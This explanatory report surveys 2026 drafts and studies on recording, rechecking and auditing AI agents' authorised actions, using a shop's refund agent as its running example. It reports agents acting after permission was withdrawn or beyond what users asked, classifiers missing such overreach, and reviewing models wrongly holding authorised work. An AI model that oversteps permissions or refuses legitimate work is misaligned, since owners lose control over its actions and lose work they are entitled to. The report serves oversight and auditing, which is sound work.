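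Suppose the agent pays the customer at 14:00. The operator then writes an approval and gets it timestamped at 14:05, and gets the outcome record timestamped at 14:06. Both timestamps are real and in the right order, but the approval came five minutes after the payment. B therefore requires the system that performs the action to obtain its own outside timestamp when it acts. If the payment company did so at 14:00, the timestamps would show that the approval came late. If the company waited until 14:10, they would look correct, so the reviewer still has to trust the company to get its timestamp promptly.

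Most shops probably can't make their payment company change how it keeps time. The transaction time on the payment company's statement is weaker evidence, but it comes from someone other than the operator and may be precise enough to show that an approval was written hours after the transaction. It won't show which of two events came first if they were a fraction of a second apart.

Timestamps also need to be frequent. Munoz's software gets them for periodic checkpoints that cover many records, not for each Permit. If checkpoints were hourly, an operator could pay a refund, approve it 40 minutes later, and get the same timestamp as for an approval written before the payment. A dishonest operator could also pick a timestamping service that would backdate records, so the verifier should choose which services to trust, as Schrock (2026) provides for in an optional part of another draft.

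For a single refund, a value computed from the approval seems to be stronger evidence than timestamps, if the payment company will store that value. Timestamps are easier to add to existing systems but leave gaps that a patient operator can exploit. Where neither is available, B requires the record to be labelled "correspondence-only". He argues that records without such a label end up being presented as stronger proof than they are. The label is unflattering, so vendors have little reason to adopt it unless customers or auditors insist.

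### Conditions that change after approval

An approval can come first, match the request exactly and still be wrong by the time the agent acts. Suppose the gateway approves the refund at 14:00. At 14:01 a shop assistant who doesn't know about the agent refunds the customer by hand. The agent's request goes out at 14:02, and the customer receives a second refund, making £90 in total. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, because the facts change between the check and the action that relies on it.

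*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published notices of repaired security flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the approval had never covered what the product did. One approved command, for example, ran with arguments that the screen had not displayed. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, a user of OpenClaw could approve a command to run a script, and the product would run it even if somebody had since rewritten the script. To reveal that change, the authorisation record would need a digest of the script as well as the command, because the command still named the same file.

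Santos-Grueiro proposes making five checks at the moment the action takes effect. The first column gives his names for them, and the rest of the table applies them to the refund.

| Recheck | What must still be true | A change that should stop the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The owner still permits this refund | She withdrew her permission at 14:01 |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The assistant has already refunded the order |
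| Dependency | Every earlier step has finished | The warehouse reopened its inspection of the kettle |
| Binding | The request is the one she approved | The amount has become £450 |
| Eligibility | This run of the agent may still act | The owner has cancelled the run |

Many systems make only part of the second check, by confirming that the version number of the item they are about to change is still the same. That doesn't detect a withdrawn permission, because withdrawing permission doesn't change the item. In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro had agents fix a software bug and publish the result, but withdrew their permission shortly before the publishing step. With only a version check, the three strongest models published without permission in all twelve attempts. When the receiving system also checked the permission, none did.

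All five checks must be made on the same approval. Suppose the owner approves the refund, the warehouse corrects its entry for the order, and she approves the refund again based on the corrected entry. She then withdraws the second approval but forgets to withdraw the first, which was based on the old entry. Software that checks separately for an approval still in force and for one based on current facts could use the first approval for one check and the second for the other, and pay the refund even though neither approval passes both.

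The final check and the action must also happen as one step, or the facts could change between them. A single database can do this by locking the order while it checks and pays. The refund is harder, because the shop stores the owner's permission and another company moves the money. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, in which the approval service checks the permission and issues a pass that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) also divides the work between the sender, which uses up the approval in the same step that reserves the action, and the receiver, which checks its own current information about permissions when it acts.

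A reservation remains usable even if the owner changes her mind after the service issues it. With a 30-second limit and clocks that are each accurate to within a second, the agent might use it up to 32 seconds after issue. A shorter limit reduces this risk but makes more legitimate refunds fail when the network is slow.

*Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) proposes that the receiving side build its own description of the operation it is about to carry out and compare that with the approval. Because this check doesn't rely on the sender's description, it would catch an amount or recipient that changed on the way. The payment company would have to install a suitable component at the point where the action takes effect. Das's draft is an individual submission and lists his related patent applications.

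Santos-Grueiro's tests give little support for relying on the agent to notice that conditions have changed, although that would be simpler. He told five models that they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then altered one of those facts during the task. Without any notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 and Gemma 4 in 34. A timely notice reduced these figures to 1, 0 and 10. When the models had a tool they could choose to use to check the current status, instead of a notice, the figures were 2, 22 and 32. The agent therefore needs to be told about the change, and some models may go ahead even then.

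An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (2025), tried to improve the agent's side of the process by rewriting prompts, watching for risky pairs of tool calls, and combining a check and the action that relied on it into one tool. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this reduced the share of runs with such flaws from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. Combining the two calls shortens the gap between the check and the action, but can't help when the change comes before the agent begins the check or within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change after the agent chooses a button and before it clicks.

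Whoever makes the final check needs current information. *The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026) notes that an approval may have been revoked even if no notice has arrived, and that a revocation can't undo a payment the provider has already made. The records should therefore include the result and time of each recheck and the version of the facts it used. Without these, a reviewer who finds that the customer received £90 can't tell whether the system skipped the check or made it a moment before the assistant's refund went through.

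## Recording the outcome

Suppose the final checks pass and the gateway sends the request for a £45 refund on order 1182. The payment company might decline it, pay it at once, pay it three days later, or pay it and then take the money back. The outcome record has to show which of these happened. If the shop treated every request it sent as a refund paid, its accounts would include refunds that never reached a customer.

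### What counts as an outcome

The "outcome" of a refund request could mean any of four events: the request leaves the shop's system, the payment company replies, a refund appears in the company's own records, or the money reaches the customer's card. The request and the reply pass through the gateway, which can record them, but somebody has to look up the other two events, perhaps days later.

Mih's capsule has a field for how far the action got, with five possible values:

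| State | Meaning for the refund | What the record must or may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The software intends to send the request but hasn't | No digest of a reply |
| Dispatched | It has sent the request and seen no result | Normally a digest of the request, and none of a reply |
| Confirmed | It has observed a result | A digest of the actual reply |
| Failed | It tried, and received a report of failure | A digest of the failure message, if there is one |
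| Reverted | Somebody has undone a completed refund | An identifier that links it to the original refund |

Software must not write "confirmed" without a digest of the reply it observed. If the digest is missing, the verifier must report a failure and treat the refund as sent but unconfirmed. This prevents a programmer from having the software write "confirmed" as soon as it sends the request. But the basic check only tests whether the digest is properly formed, so it would accept a digest of "refund pending" as well as one of "refund paid". Somebody therefore has to keep the reply itself for the reviewer to read.

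The Closure Record that Munoz defines contains one digest of the bytes the payment company returned and another of the bytes the gateway passed to the agent's software. If the company answered "pending" and the agent received "paid", the digests would differ. They would also differ if the gateway had only changed the reply's layout, so a reviewer needs the text of both replies to know which happened. The record also holds the status, timing and accounting details, and the digest of the request, which Munoz's software copies from the Permit.

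Munoz computes these two digests from the raw bytes, whereas Mih first puts the whole reply in canonical form. Mih also forbids numbers with a fractional part in the data he digests, so a reply that gives an amount as 45.5 would seem to need rewriting first. Anyone starting from the payment company's copy would then have to make the same change to get the same digest.

An agent that makes hundreds of look-ups an hour may not need an outcome record for each one. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) requires one only for "material" actions, such as moving money, changing a contract or making a decision that affects somebody's rights. The refund clearly qualifies. Looking up the customer's address may qualify too, because material actions include access to data that regulations protect. The draft is an individual submission by Emirdag, who works for VERIDIC.

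### A refund that times out

Suppose the gateway sends the refund request and receives no reply within 30 seconds. It can't determine whether the request never arrived, the payment company is still working on it, or the company paid the customer but its reply got lost.

The correct state is therefore "dispatched". "Failed" would mean that the result is known, and an agent that read it might reasonably send a new refund.

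Mih's August revision separately records why the attempt ended and what the software knows about its effect. If the gateway had timed out while waiting for the shop owner's approval, the reason would also be "timeout", but the effect would be "not_applicable" because no request had left the shop. When the timeout comes after the request is sent, the effect is "dispatched_unconfirmed". A reviewer who searched only for timeouts would mix up refunds that can't have happened with refunds that may have.

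The gateway can then ask the payment company what became of the request. The complete history might look like this:

| Time | Event | New record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The gateway allows the refund | An authorisation record, and an outcome record marked "planned" |
| 14:00:01 | The gateway sends the request | "Dispatched", with a digest of the request |
| 14:00:31 | The gateway stops waiting | "Dispatched", with "timeout" as the reason |
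| 14:10 | The payment company answers a status query: it paid the refund | "Confirmed", with a digest of that answer |
| Three days later | The customer's bank returns the money because the account has closed | "Reverted" |

Under Mih's rules, a later confirmation or reversal goes into a new capsule, and nobody edits the old one. The capsules for one action share an identifier, so a reviewer can collect them and see what the shop knew at each moment. For example, the reviewer could tell that the refund was still unconfirmed when the owner approved a replacement kettle at 14:05.

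Even if the payment company had found no refund at 14:10, the gateway couldn't safely write "failed", because a delayed request might arrive at 14:12. The gateway could try again with the same idempotency key, provided the company honours the key. Until it has a confirmed result, the gateway should count the £45 towards any daily limit. Otherwise an agent could exceed the limit during a network fault, because refunds still awaiting a reply wouldn't count towards it.

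If many refunds time out together, the shop has to decide which to investigate first. Mih's capsule includes a four-step scale of how hard an effect is to undo, from "two_way" to "one_way_terminal". An unconfirmed payment to a stranger's account would deserve attention before an unconfirmed change to a draft email.

### Who vouches for the outcome

A reviewer also needs to know who observed the result. Mih's capsule has the label "gate_executed" if the gateway sent the refund and received the reply itself, and "runtime_claimed" if the gateway only gave permission and the agent's software later reported that it had made the refund. A more recent label, "host_served_observed", means that the software that writes the capsule received a report from the computer hosting the service but did not observe the event itself.

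Mih ranks "gate_executed" above the other two, which he treats as equal. A verifier must give an unfamiliar label no more weight than "runtime_claimed", so a vendor can't gain extra trust by inventing a label such as "fully_verified". The ranking reflects how directly someone observed the result, not whether that observer is honest, so if the shop runs its own gateway, a verifier still has to trust the shop even when the label is "gate_executed".

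Every state except "planned" needs one of these labels. Requiring one for "failed" is sensible because a false report of failure can do as much harm as a false report of success. If the agent's software wrongly reported that a refund had failed, the owner might pay the customer again.

The payment company is in a better position to vouch for the refund, since it moves the money and doesn't work for the agent's operator. Mih defines three levels of evidence from the other party. At the lowest level, only the operator has signed. At the middle level, the other party has acknowledged receiving the operator's statement. At the highest level, the other party has also signed a result.

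A basic verifier works out the level from the fields in the capsule without checking the other party's signature. One of those fields is a true-or-false value that records whether the other party signed a result, and whoever wrote the capsule fills it in. A dishonest operator could therefore invent a digest, set the value to "true" and appear to have reached the highest level. The reviewer has to obtain the payment company's signed statement and check it separately. A small shop probably can't persuade its payment company to produce one in this format, so the reviewer may have to use the company's ordinary transaction history instead.

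### When a tool reports success

An accurate success message can still mislead, because it may confirm only that a command was delivered. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) describes an industrial control system that receives a command to change its configuration. The system that gave the command gets a success message when the command goes out, but the affected service then fails to restart because of a resource conflict.

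They propose a signed receipt that contains the executing system's claim about the outcome, and in this example they tie it to the step that checks the restart. The timing matters more than the signature here, because a receipt signed when the system accepted the command would have contained the same misleading success. Checking after the restart would have revealed the fault, although the reviewer would still be relying on the system's own report.

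The reply can also be forged. Mih warns in his August revision that "confirmed" means only that the software observed a reply and recorded its digest. If an attacker intercepted the refund request and sent back "paid", an uncompromised gateway would write a valid "confirmed" record for a refund that never happened. Mih's design doesn't prevent this, but relies on later records from an independent source, such as the payment company's statement, to contradict the false one.

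*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, also an individual draft, by Toraman (2026) of NordenSoft, limits what a receipt is meant to show. A receipt shows that the record was issued with a particular key and has not been altered since. It does not show that the agent acted correctly, safely or wisely, or that its inputs were true or complete. It also does not show that a named person approved this exact action beforehand, that the machine or service that received the instruction succeeded, or that anything physically happened.

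The first version of the draft used the phrase "real-world outcome" for the last three of these. Toraman separated them after reviewers discussed it on the SCITT mailing list in July 2026, because each can be false while the others are true. Suppose an agent tells a warehouse machine to move a pallet, and the manager has approved the move. A faulty sensor triggers a report from the machine that it has finished, but the pallet is still on the floor. A single result of "receipt valid" would hide this, so Toraman wants verifiers to report separately on the approval, the machine's report and the physical effect.

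That would help a reviewer, but nobody can yet test whether a verifier does it properly, because the draft doesn't define the extra documents a verifier would need or the format of its results. For payments, Toraman has published a companion draft that lets a reviewer check a transfer against a public ledger. That could work for a cryptocurrency payment, but a refund to an ordinary bank card doesn't appear on one.

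### Comparing predicted and observed effects

Morrow and Sogomonian leave it to whoever relies on the receipt to compare the expected outcome with the actual one. They also let the claim about the outcome take any form, so a shop that adopts their design has to write its own tests. For the refund, the gateway could list the expected changes before it sends the request and look for them afterwards:

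| Expected change | Where to look afterwards | A problem this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One new refund on order 1182 | The payment company's list of refunds for that order | A retry produced a second refund |
| £45 to the original card | The details of the new refund | The amount or the card changed on the way |
| An entry in the shop's live account | The account statement | The request went to the test system |
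| No change to other orders | The company's full list of refunds for the day | The software also refunded order 1183 |

The gateway should derive these expectations from the approved request. If the agent wrote them, it could describe whatever it was about to do, and the observed effects would match its description even if they exceeded what the owner had allowed.

The gateway also needs to check for refunds on the order both before and after the new request. If order 1182 already had a refund at 13:50, finding one at 14:10 doesn't show that the new request succeeded. The second check should not use the tool that made the change. A tool that has wrongly recorded a refund as paid may repeat the error, whereas a separate read-only connection to the payment company would show the company's own records.

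The last row of the table is the easiest to leave out, because people naturally check for the change they wanted. A search for the refund on order 1182 would find that refund but no others. The full list of refunds takes longer to check, and it will include those that staff made by hand in the meantime, so a difference isn't necessarily the agent's fault.

Some effects also take time to appear. A card refund may not show on a statement for several days, so a check after ten seconds would wrongly suggest that it had failed. The shop should set a date for the check when it sends the request, and record the outcome as unconfirmed until then. Morrow and Sogomonian accept that outside evidence won't always be available. The reviewer then has only the claim of the system that acted, and should label it as a claim.

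### One combined record or two linked ones

Emirdag's format comes close to putting the permission and the outcome in one record. Along with the outcome, it has fields for the agent's access token, the chain of people and systems that delegated the work, and the policies that applied. One signature covers the whole record, so nobody has to match two records or worry about losing one of them.

However, Emirdag's record comes after the action, so somebody could have written its account of the permission to fit what the agent did. The format also can't easily represent a refusal, because none of the five permitted outcomes ("completed", "failed", "partially_completed", "reversed" and "pending_confirmation") means that the gateway stopped the request. The fields for the token and the delegation chain are optional, so a valid record may contain an outcome and very little about who permitted the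 action.

Munoz's pair avoids these problems because the Permit exists as soon as the decision is made, even if the decision is a refusal. However, the operator has to produce and keep both parts. If the Permit for an allowed request contains a digest of the request, Munoz requires a Closure Record once the gateway has sent the request, but he notes that his company's software doesn't yet fully meet this requirement. The software signs the two parts separately but stores the Closure Record as extra fields in the Permit's entry in the main database, with a copy in a ledger. An administrator who deleted that entry would remove both parts from that database.

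Linking records in different formats creates another difficulty. Mih's capsule can refer to one of Munoz's Permits by its digest, so a shop could use a Permit for the decision and a capsule for the outcome. But Munoz leaves some fields out of a request's digest and Mih forbids leaving any out, so the two records would contain different digests for the same honest refund. Mih compares digests only where both formats declare compatible methods, and otherwise treats the comparison as indeterminate. The reviewer should follow the capsule's reference to the Permit and, if possible, recompute both request digests from a saved copy of the request.

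For refunds, two linked records seem worth the extra work, because a dispute is likely to be about when the permission existed or whether the gateway refused. A combined record may be enough for actions that are easy to undo. It can also serve as a summary if it includes the digest of an earlier authorisation record, so that the reviewer can check the original.

### Work that takes a long time or never ends

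Suppose the owner tells the agent to work through the returns list overnight, and treats the whole list as one action. The agent stops responding after twelve refunds. If the software writes an outcome record only when the action ends, the owner finds no record in the morning, just as if the agent had never started.

Emirdag's design does not record an action that starts but never finishes. It requires exactly one record for each material action, with the completion time as the main timestamp. The records are numbered consecutively so that a reviewer can notice a missing one, but an unfinished action never receives a number and so leaves no gap. Treating each refund as a separate action would preserve records of the first twelve, but it would not show that the agent had begun the thirteenth.

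To avoid this, the software can write a record when the work enters a state, without waiting for it to leave. It writes "planned" before sending a refund, "dispatched" when sending it, and "confirmed" when the reply arrives. If the agent stops during the thirteenth refund, the last record shows roughly where. Mih's five states allow this, but his general requirement is a record for each verdict, so a shop that wants one at every change of state should add its own rule.

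Mih's August revision does apply the idea to decisions that are waiting for a person. The software writes one capsule when it passes a request to somebody and a second, linked capsule when that person answers. The first capsule never changes. A reviewer can find every unanswered request by looking for request capsules that no later capsule has closed. If the person postpones the decision, the capsule can include a time limit in seconds, counted from the capsule's timestamp, so two reviewers with the same records will agree on whether the limit has passed.

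A record of entry shows that a state began, not that the work is still going on. A "dispatched" record from Monday looks the same on Friday whether the payment company is still processing the refund or the agent crashed a second after sending it. Regular progress records would help. If the agent wrote one every minute and the last was at 02:14, the owner would know to start looking from that time, though not what went wrong.

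A crash can also happen between writing the record and sending the request. If the software writes "dispatched" first, it may leave a record of a request that was never sent. If it sends the request first, a payment may go through without that record. Writing the record first is safer, because a false record leads somebody to check with the payment company, while a missing one may go unnoticed.

The agent itself may also change during a long job. If the operator installs a new model halfway through the list, a reviewer will want to know which model made which refund. Mih recommends giving each configuration its own identifier and writing a special capsule at the changeover. The operator may not add the identifier to capsules already written.

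When the recording system fails while the agent keeps working, the operator has to reconstruct the missing outcomes from the payment company's statement. Mih requires these records to carry the label "backfilled", a digest of the source, the time the source gives for the refund, and the time of the import. If the two times are identical, a verifier must report a failure, because an operator could match them to make an old refund look freshly recorded. Registering the new record in a transparency log proves when the operator registered it but provides no further evidence of when the customer received the money.

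## Matching the records and judging the mismatches

Suppose another shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to €100 until 17:00, provided the gateway approves each one. At the end of one day the shop has 400 authorisation records, with 380 approvals and 20 refusals. It also has 380 outcome records, one for each refund the payment company confirmed.

The owner sees 380 approvals and 380 refunds but can't tell from the equal totals whether the agent kept to its limits, because the approvals may not belong to those refunds. To find out, a reviewer has to match each refund with its own approval.

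### The reviewer's procedure

1. Join the two sets of records on the identifier of the request, and keep every record that has no partner. Software that lists only complete pairs would drop the refunds that nobody authorised. If one refund has several outcome records, such as "dispatched" and then "confirmed", group them first so that it counts once. Flag any two refunds that cite the same approval.
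2. Verify the signature on every record, using a public key from a source other than the record itself. Set aside any record that fails, but keep it, because somebody may have altered it for a reason.
3. Test order and expiry. The approval must have existed before the software sent the request, and must still have applied at that moment.
4. Compare the digest of the approved request with the digest of the request that the software sent. If they differ, obtain both texts, because two programs may only have written the same number differently. If the software copied the digest from the approval, compare the approved amount with the payment company's figures instead.
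5. Test each limit separately: tool, target, amount, recipient, number and time. Write "pass", "fail" or "can't tell" for each, and continue after a failure, because a refund may break two limits at once.
6. Classify each item as compliant, a violation or undecidable. Undecidable means that the surviving records fit both compliance and a violation.
7. Escalate the violations and the undecidable items to a named person. For each one, state which further document would settle it and when the shop needs an answer.

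### Eleven mismatches behind equal totals

Of the 380 refunds, 376 cite a request the gateway allowed, one cites a request it refused, and three cite no request. The join also leaves 23 authorisation records without an outcome. Nineteen are refusals, which should have none, and four are approvals.

The totals agree only because four approved refunds have no outcome and four other refunds happened without an approval. Of the 376 refunds that cite an approval, two have a different amount from the one approved and one went out at 17:04. So 373 pairs pass, and the reviewer has 11 items to examine.

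| Mismatch | Number | Verdict | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund cites a refused request | 1 | Violation | A later approval that the outcome record should have cited |
| The amount differs from the approved one | 2 | Violation | A second approval for the new amount |
| The software sent the request at 17:04 | 1 | Violation | Proof that the clock was wrong, or an extension by the owner |
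| The refund cites no request | 3 | Violation, unless a record is missing | An approval for the same order, amount and card |
| An approved request has no outcome | 4 | Undecidable | The payment company's list of refunds |

Suppose one of the two altered refunds went from €40 to €400 and the other from €62 to €26. The €400 refund also breaks the owner's limit. The €26 refund is under the limit, but the gateway never allowed that amount, and the shop still owes the customer €36.

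The reviewer should compare the three refunds that cite no request with the four approvals that have no outcome. If a refund has the same order, amount and card as one of those approvals, the software probably dropped the reference, which would explain both flags. If it matches none of them, an employee may have paid it by hand, the agent may have bypassed the gateway, or the gateway may have lost the approval. A lost approval would leave a gap in the gateway's record numbers if they are consecutive.

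The reviewer can't mark the four approvals without an outcome as compliant until the payment company has answered. They may be harmless. The agent could have crashed before sending the request, the request could have timed out, or the software could have lost the outcome record after a normal payment. But a refund that went out with the wrong amount could have left the same records.

Munoz also lists steps that a verifier must take, but they start from a Permit and would miss five of these items. The verifier checks signatures and log entries, compares the digests, and confirms that each approved request with a digest has an outcome record. These checks would reveal the four missing outcomes and, if the software computed both digests independently, the two altered amounts. The steps don't include searching for refunds made without a Permit or after a refusal, or checking whether a refund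 came too late.

### An automated validator

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a program that automates much of the procedure. Rhodes and Kang both work for a vendor, AlphaBitCore, and they tested only a prototype they had designed.

The program takes three inputs. The contract (C) states who the agent acts for, what it may do, under which policy and for how long. The event stream (T) is a signed log of decisions and effects, in which each event points to the one that led to it. The replay context (R) holds the software versions, settings and outside data that a reviewer would need to repeat the run. The program accepts a run if its data are well formed (WF) and five conditions, called invariants, all hold:

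PoE(C, T, R) = 1 ⇔ WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ

| Invariant | What must hold | What it would flag on the refund day |
|---|---|---|
| I₁ | A signed approval of the whole job, valid and not revoked, comes before every action that has an effect | Nothing |
| I₂ | Each such action points to an earlier gateway decision that allowed that type of action, and the contract is still in force | The refused refund, the three that cite no request, and the one at 17:04 |
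| I₃ | No action with an effect follows from a refusal | The refused refund again |
| I₄ | The log's signatures, digests and sequence numbers fit together | Nothing |
| I₅ₐ | A digest of the recorded versions, settings and inputs matches the replay context | Nothing |

In the worked example, an agent has to look up how a share's price changed over two weeks. It asks for four broad families of permission, the policy turns these into 13 specific ones, and the agent uses two of them. To check the price look-up, the validator finds the gateway decision that the event points to, verifies its signature, and confirms that the permitted scope includes "web.fetch.market_price".

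Rhodes and Kang suppose that the agent also tries to place an order with a broker. The gateway refuses, and the refusal goes into the log. If the log later shows a trade that follows from the refused request, I₃ fails. If an attacker replaces the stored price data, the digests no longer match and I₄ or I₅ₐ fails. A trade that never reached the log would break none of the invariants.

As published, the validator wouldn't flag the other six items on the refund day. I₂ tests the type of action, and none of the five invariants compares the approved amount with the amount sent, so the shop would have to add that comparison or write the amount into the permission. The invariants also don't require an approval to have an outcome. These six are the items Munoz's steps can find, so a shop that ran both checks could find all 11.

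The validator continues after a failure and returns the names of the invariants that failed, but not the events responsible. If the shop submitted the whole day as one job, it would learn that I₂ and I₃ had failed, but not which refunds to look at. Submitting each refund as a separate job would avoid this.

The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each job on one desktop computer. This raised the time for a single action by 65.9%, from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but the time for a batch of 50 parallel actions by only 4.4%, from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds. The delay would hardly matter for a refund, which has to wait for a payment company's reply over the internet. These figures cover the gateway's decision and the writing of the log, but their breakdown has no entry for running the validator afterwards. A log of eight events compresses to about 1.1 kilobytes, but the stored inputs may need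 ten to a hundred times more space.

The detection tests bypassed the gateway in some runs and replaced, reordered or deleted log events in others, with 10,000 trials for each type of attack. The validator rejected every corrupted log and no intact one. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from the design and doesn't establish that the system is secure.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the probability that an attacker gets the validator to accept a run that broke a rule. The limit is the sum of a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography and three other terms: ε_tc for an effect missing from the log, ε_dep for an undeclared input, and ε_clock for a clock error. The paper doesn't estimate these three terms, which depend on how a company runs its systems.

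A more varied test could use the cases in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), which plans a benchmark for systems that decide whether to accept an agent's work. These include an expired or already used approval, genuine evidence attached to the wrong digest, and a passing result that hides a contradictory failure. The benchmark would also compare a full check with weaker ones, such as only confirming that the evidence has a signature, to measure how much the extra checks add.

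### A refund that passes every check

At 11:20, the agent refunded €60 to the card that had paid for a lamp. The gateway had allowed exactly that refund, and it was within every limit. But the owner had wanted refunds for customers whose goods arrived faulty, and this customer had written only that he had found the lamp cheaper elsewhere.

The refund is among the 373 pairs that passed. Both records are accurate and they agree, so matching them can't reveal the problem. None of the owner's limits tested whether the goods were faulty. Rhodes and Kang accept the same limitation in their validator, which will pass a harmful action if the contract permits it.

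Somebody therefore has to read the customer's message and judge whether the refund was what the owner had asked for. Several studies from 2026 measured how well people and language models make similar judgements, though most tested decisions made before an action rather than reviews afterwards.

### How well people and models judge

People are bad at reviewing actions in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic classifier, a language model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

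Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. A reviewer with 11 flagged refunds to check also has an easier job than a programmer facing a fiftieth prompt. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they look harder at a few important decisions than at many small ones.

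The classifier is less accurate when an agent tries to help but goes further than the user asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It may also be higher for violations in general, because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, and leaves out any that nobody noticed.

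In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A refund reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "deal with the refunds" as permission for any refund.

The classifier did much worse in AmPermBench, a test with deliberately vague requests. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of that test, Claude Code let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Judging by the published counts, 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows some kinds of action, such as editing files within a project, without a check. A language model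 first labelled which actions went too far, and people then checked its labels. Because the requests were so vague, some of those labels are open to dispute.

Models can do far better when the permission is explicit. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept each action the same and changed only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed while a delegation was active and forbidden after it was withdrawn. Two of the eight systems they tested judged all 160 cases correctly.

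They then tested the models on 1,215 requests from public examples of software that enforces formal access rules, using that software's decisions as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%, GPT-OSS Safeguard on 84.2% and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on 69.4%. The larger Qwen model wrongly approved one request, in which Bob wanted to view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard's errors were mostly wrong refusals, as it refused 174 of the 767 requests that the rules allowed.

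Jing and colleagues also found that a model's failure to answer can be mistaken for caution. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B to present its findings and evidence in a fixed structure, it gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. The test system blocked all of those actions, so a simple count would have treated them as refusals. A reviewer who uses a model should therefore record "no verdict" separately from "violation".

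Other models raise too many false alarms even when given good evidence. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 model set-ups on 106 workplace scenarios, many based on public incidents. The models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorised actions but wrongly allowed only 1.0% of unsafe ones.

In one pair of scenarios, an agent was about to send benefit recipients notices telling them to repay money. In the first, a legal review had found the method of calculation unlawful, and all 30 set-ups correctly held the notices. In the second, signed checks confirmed the legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and the procedure, but 24 of the 30 still held the notice. Those decisions seem to have been based on the resemblance to a known scandal instead of the evidence. The benchmark's owners assigned the labels themselves. When they instead used the majority view of three other raters,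 the share of authorised actions wrongly held rose to 41.1%.

These results suggest that the wording of the permission matters at least as much as the choice of model. The wording also affects how the agent behaves. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a benchmark in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do. When the researchers removed that statement, the rate of unrequested actions rose to 17.1%.

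Long logs can also make it hard to find where a job went wrong, even when a reviewer knows that it did. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the decisive mistake in 126 failed agent runs. The best model in their main comparison, GPT-5.5, named the correct step in 45.2% of the runs, against 11.9% for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% when tested separately. Most of these mistakes may not have involved permissions, but the result supports matching records first, because each mismatch identifies a specific action.

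Models were also only moderately good at spotting excessive permissions before an agent ran. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the excess permissions and raises few false alarms. The best model scored 0.695, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission.

### Separating the reviewer from the agent

A model that reviews its own work may repeat the mistake it made while acting. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that the same system may act and then explain and validate what it did. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring logs, but only four clearly showed that the result was checked independently of the agent. They chose sources with plenty of technical detail, and some companies may have independent checks that they don't describe in public.

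Running a check in a new session with the same model gives only limited independence. The new session hasn't seen the earlier conversation, but it has the same weaknesses, and the same team still runs it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* includes a test case in which a check of this kind is mislabelled as organisational independence.

The agent's own explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's messages and the results of its tools from the classifier's input, which leaves the user's messages and the agent's actions. The classifier was worse at recognising actions that went too far when its input included the agent's messages and tool results. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the number of misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. For the refund agent, this suggests giving the reviewer the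 owner's instructions, the customer's message and the refund, but not the agent's reason for paying it.

A team that tests its reviewer also needs an answer key made without that reviewer. In part of CatchBench, the answer key counted a permission as excessive only if two models had both marked it. Either model, if tested against that key, would have found every excess permission. Zhao and colleagues therefore scored a third model, though they caution that models from different companies may share the same preferences.

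Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily improve the result. When Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve each request, they prevented one wrong approval but rejected another 171 lawful requests. In a review after the event, those extra rejections would be false alarms that somebody had to investigate.

### When violations are rare

When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that most flags are wrong. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which five are violations. A reviewing model detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted actions. It flags four of the five violations and about 100 of the 9,995 permitted actions, so only about 4% of its flags are correct.

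In general, if there are n actions and v violations, and the model has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are real is:

d × v / (d × v + f × (n − v))

The table applies some of the measured rates to the same 10,000 actions. The tests used different kinds of violation, and several used unusually difficult cases, so the table shows how much the rates matter but doesn't rank the models.

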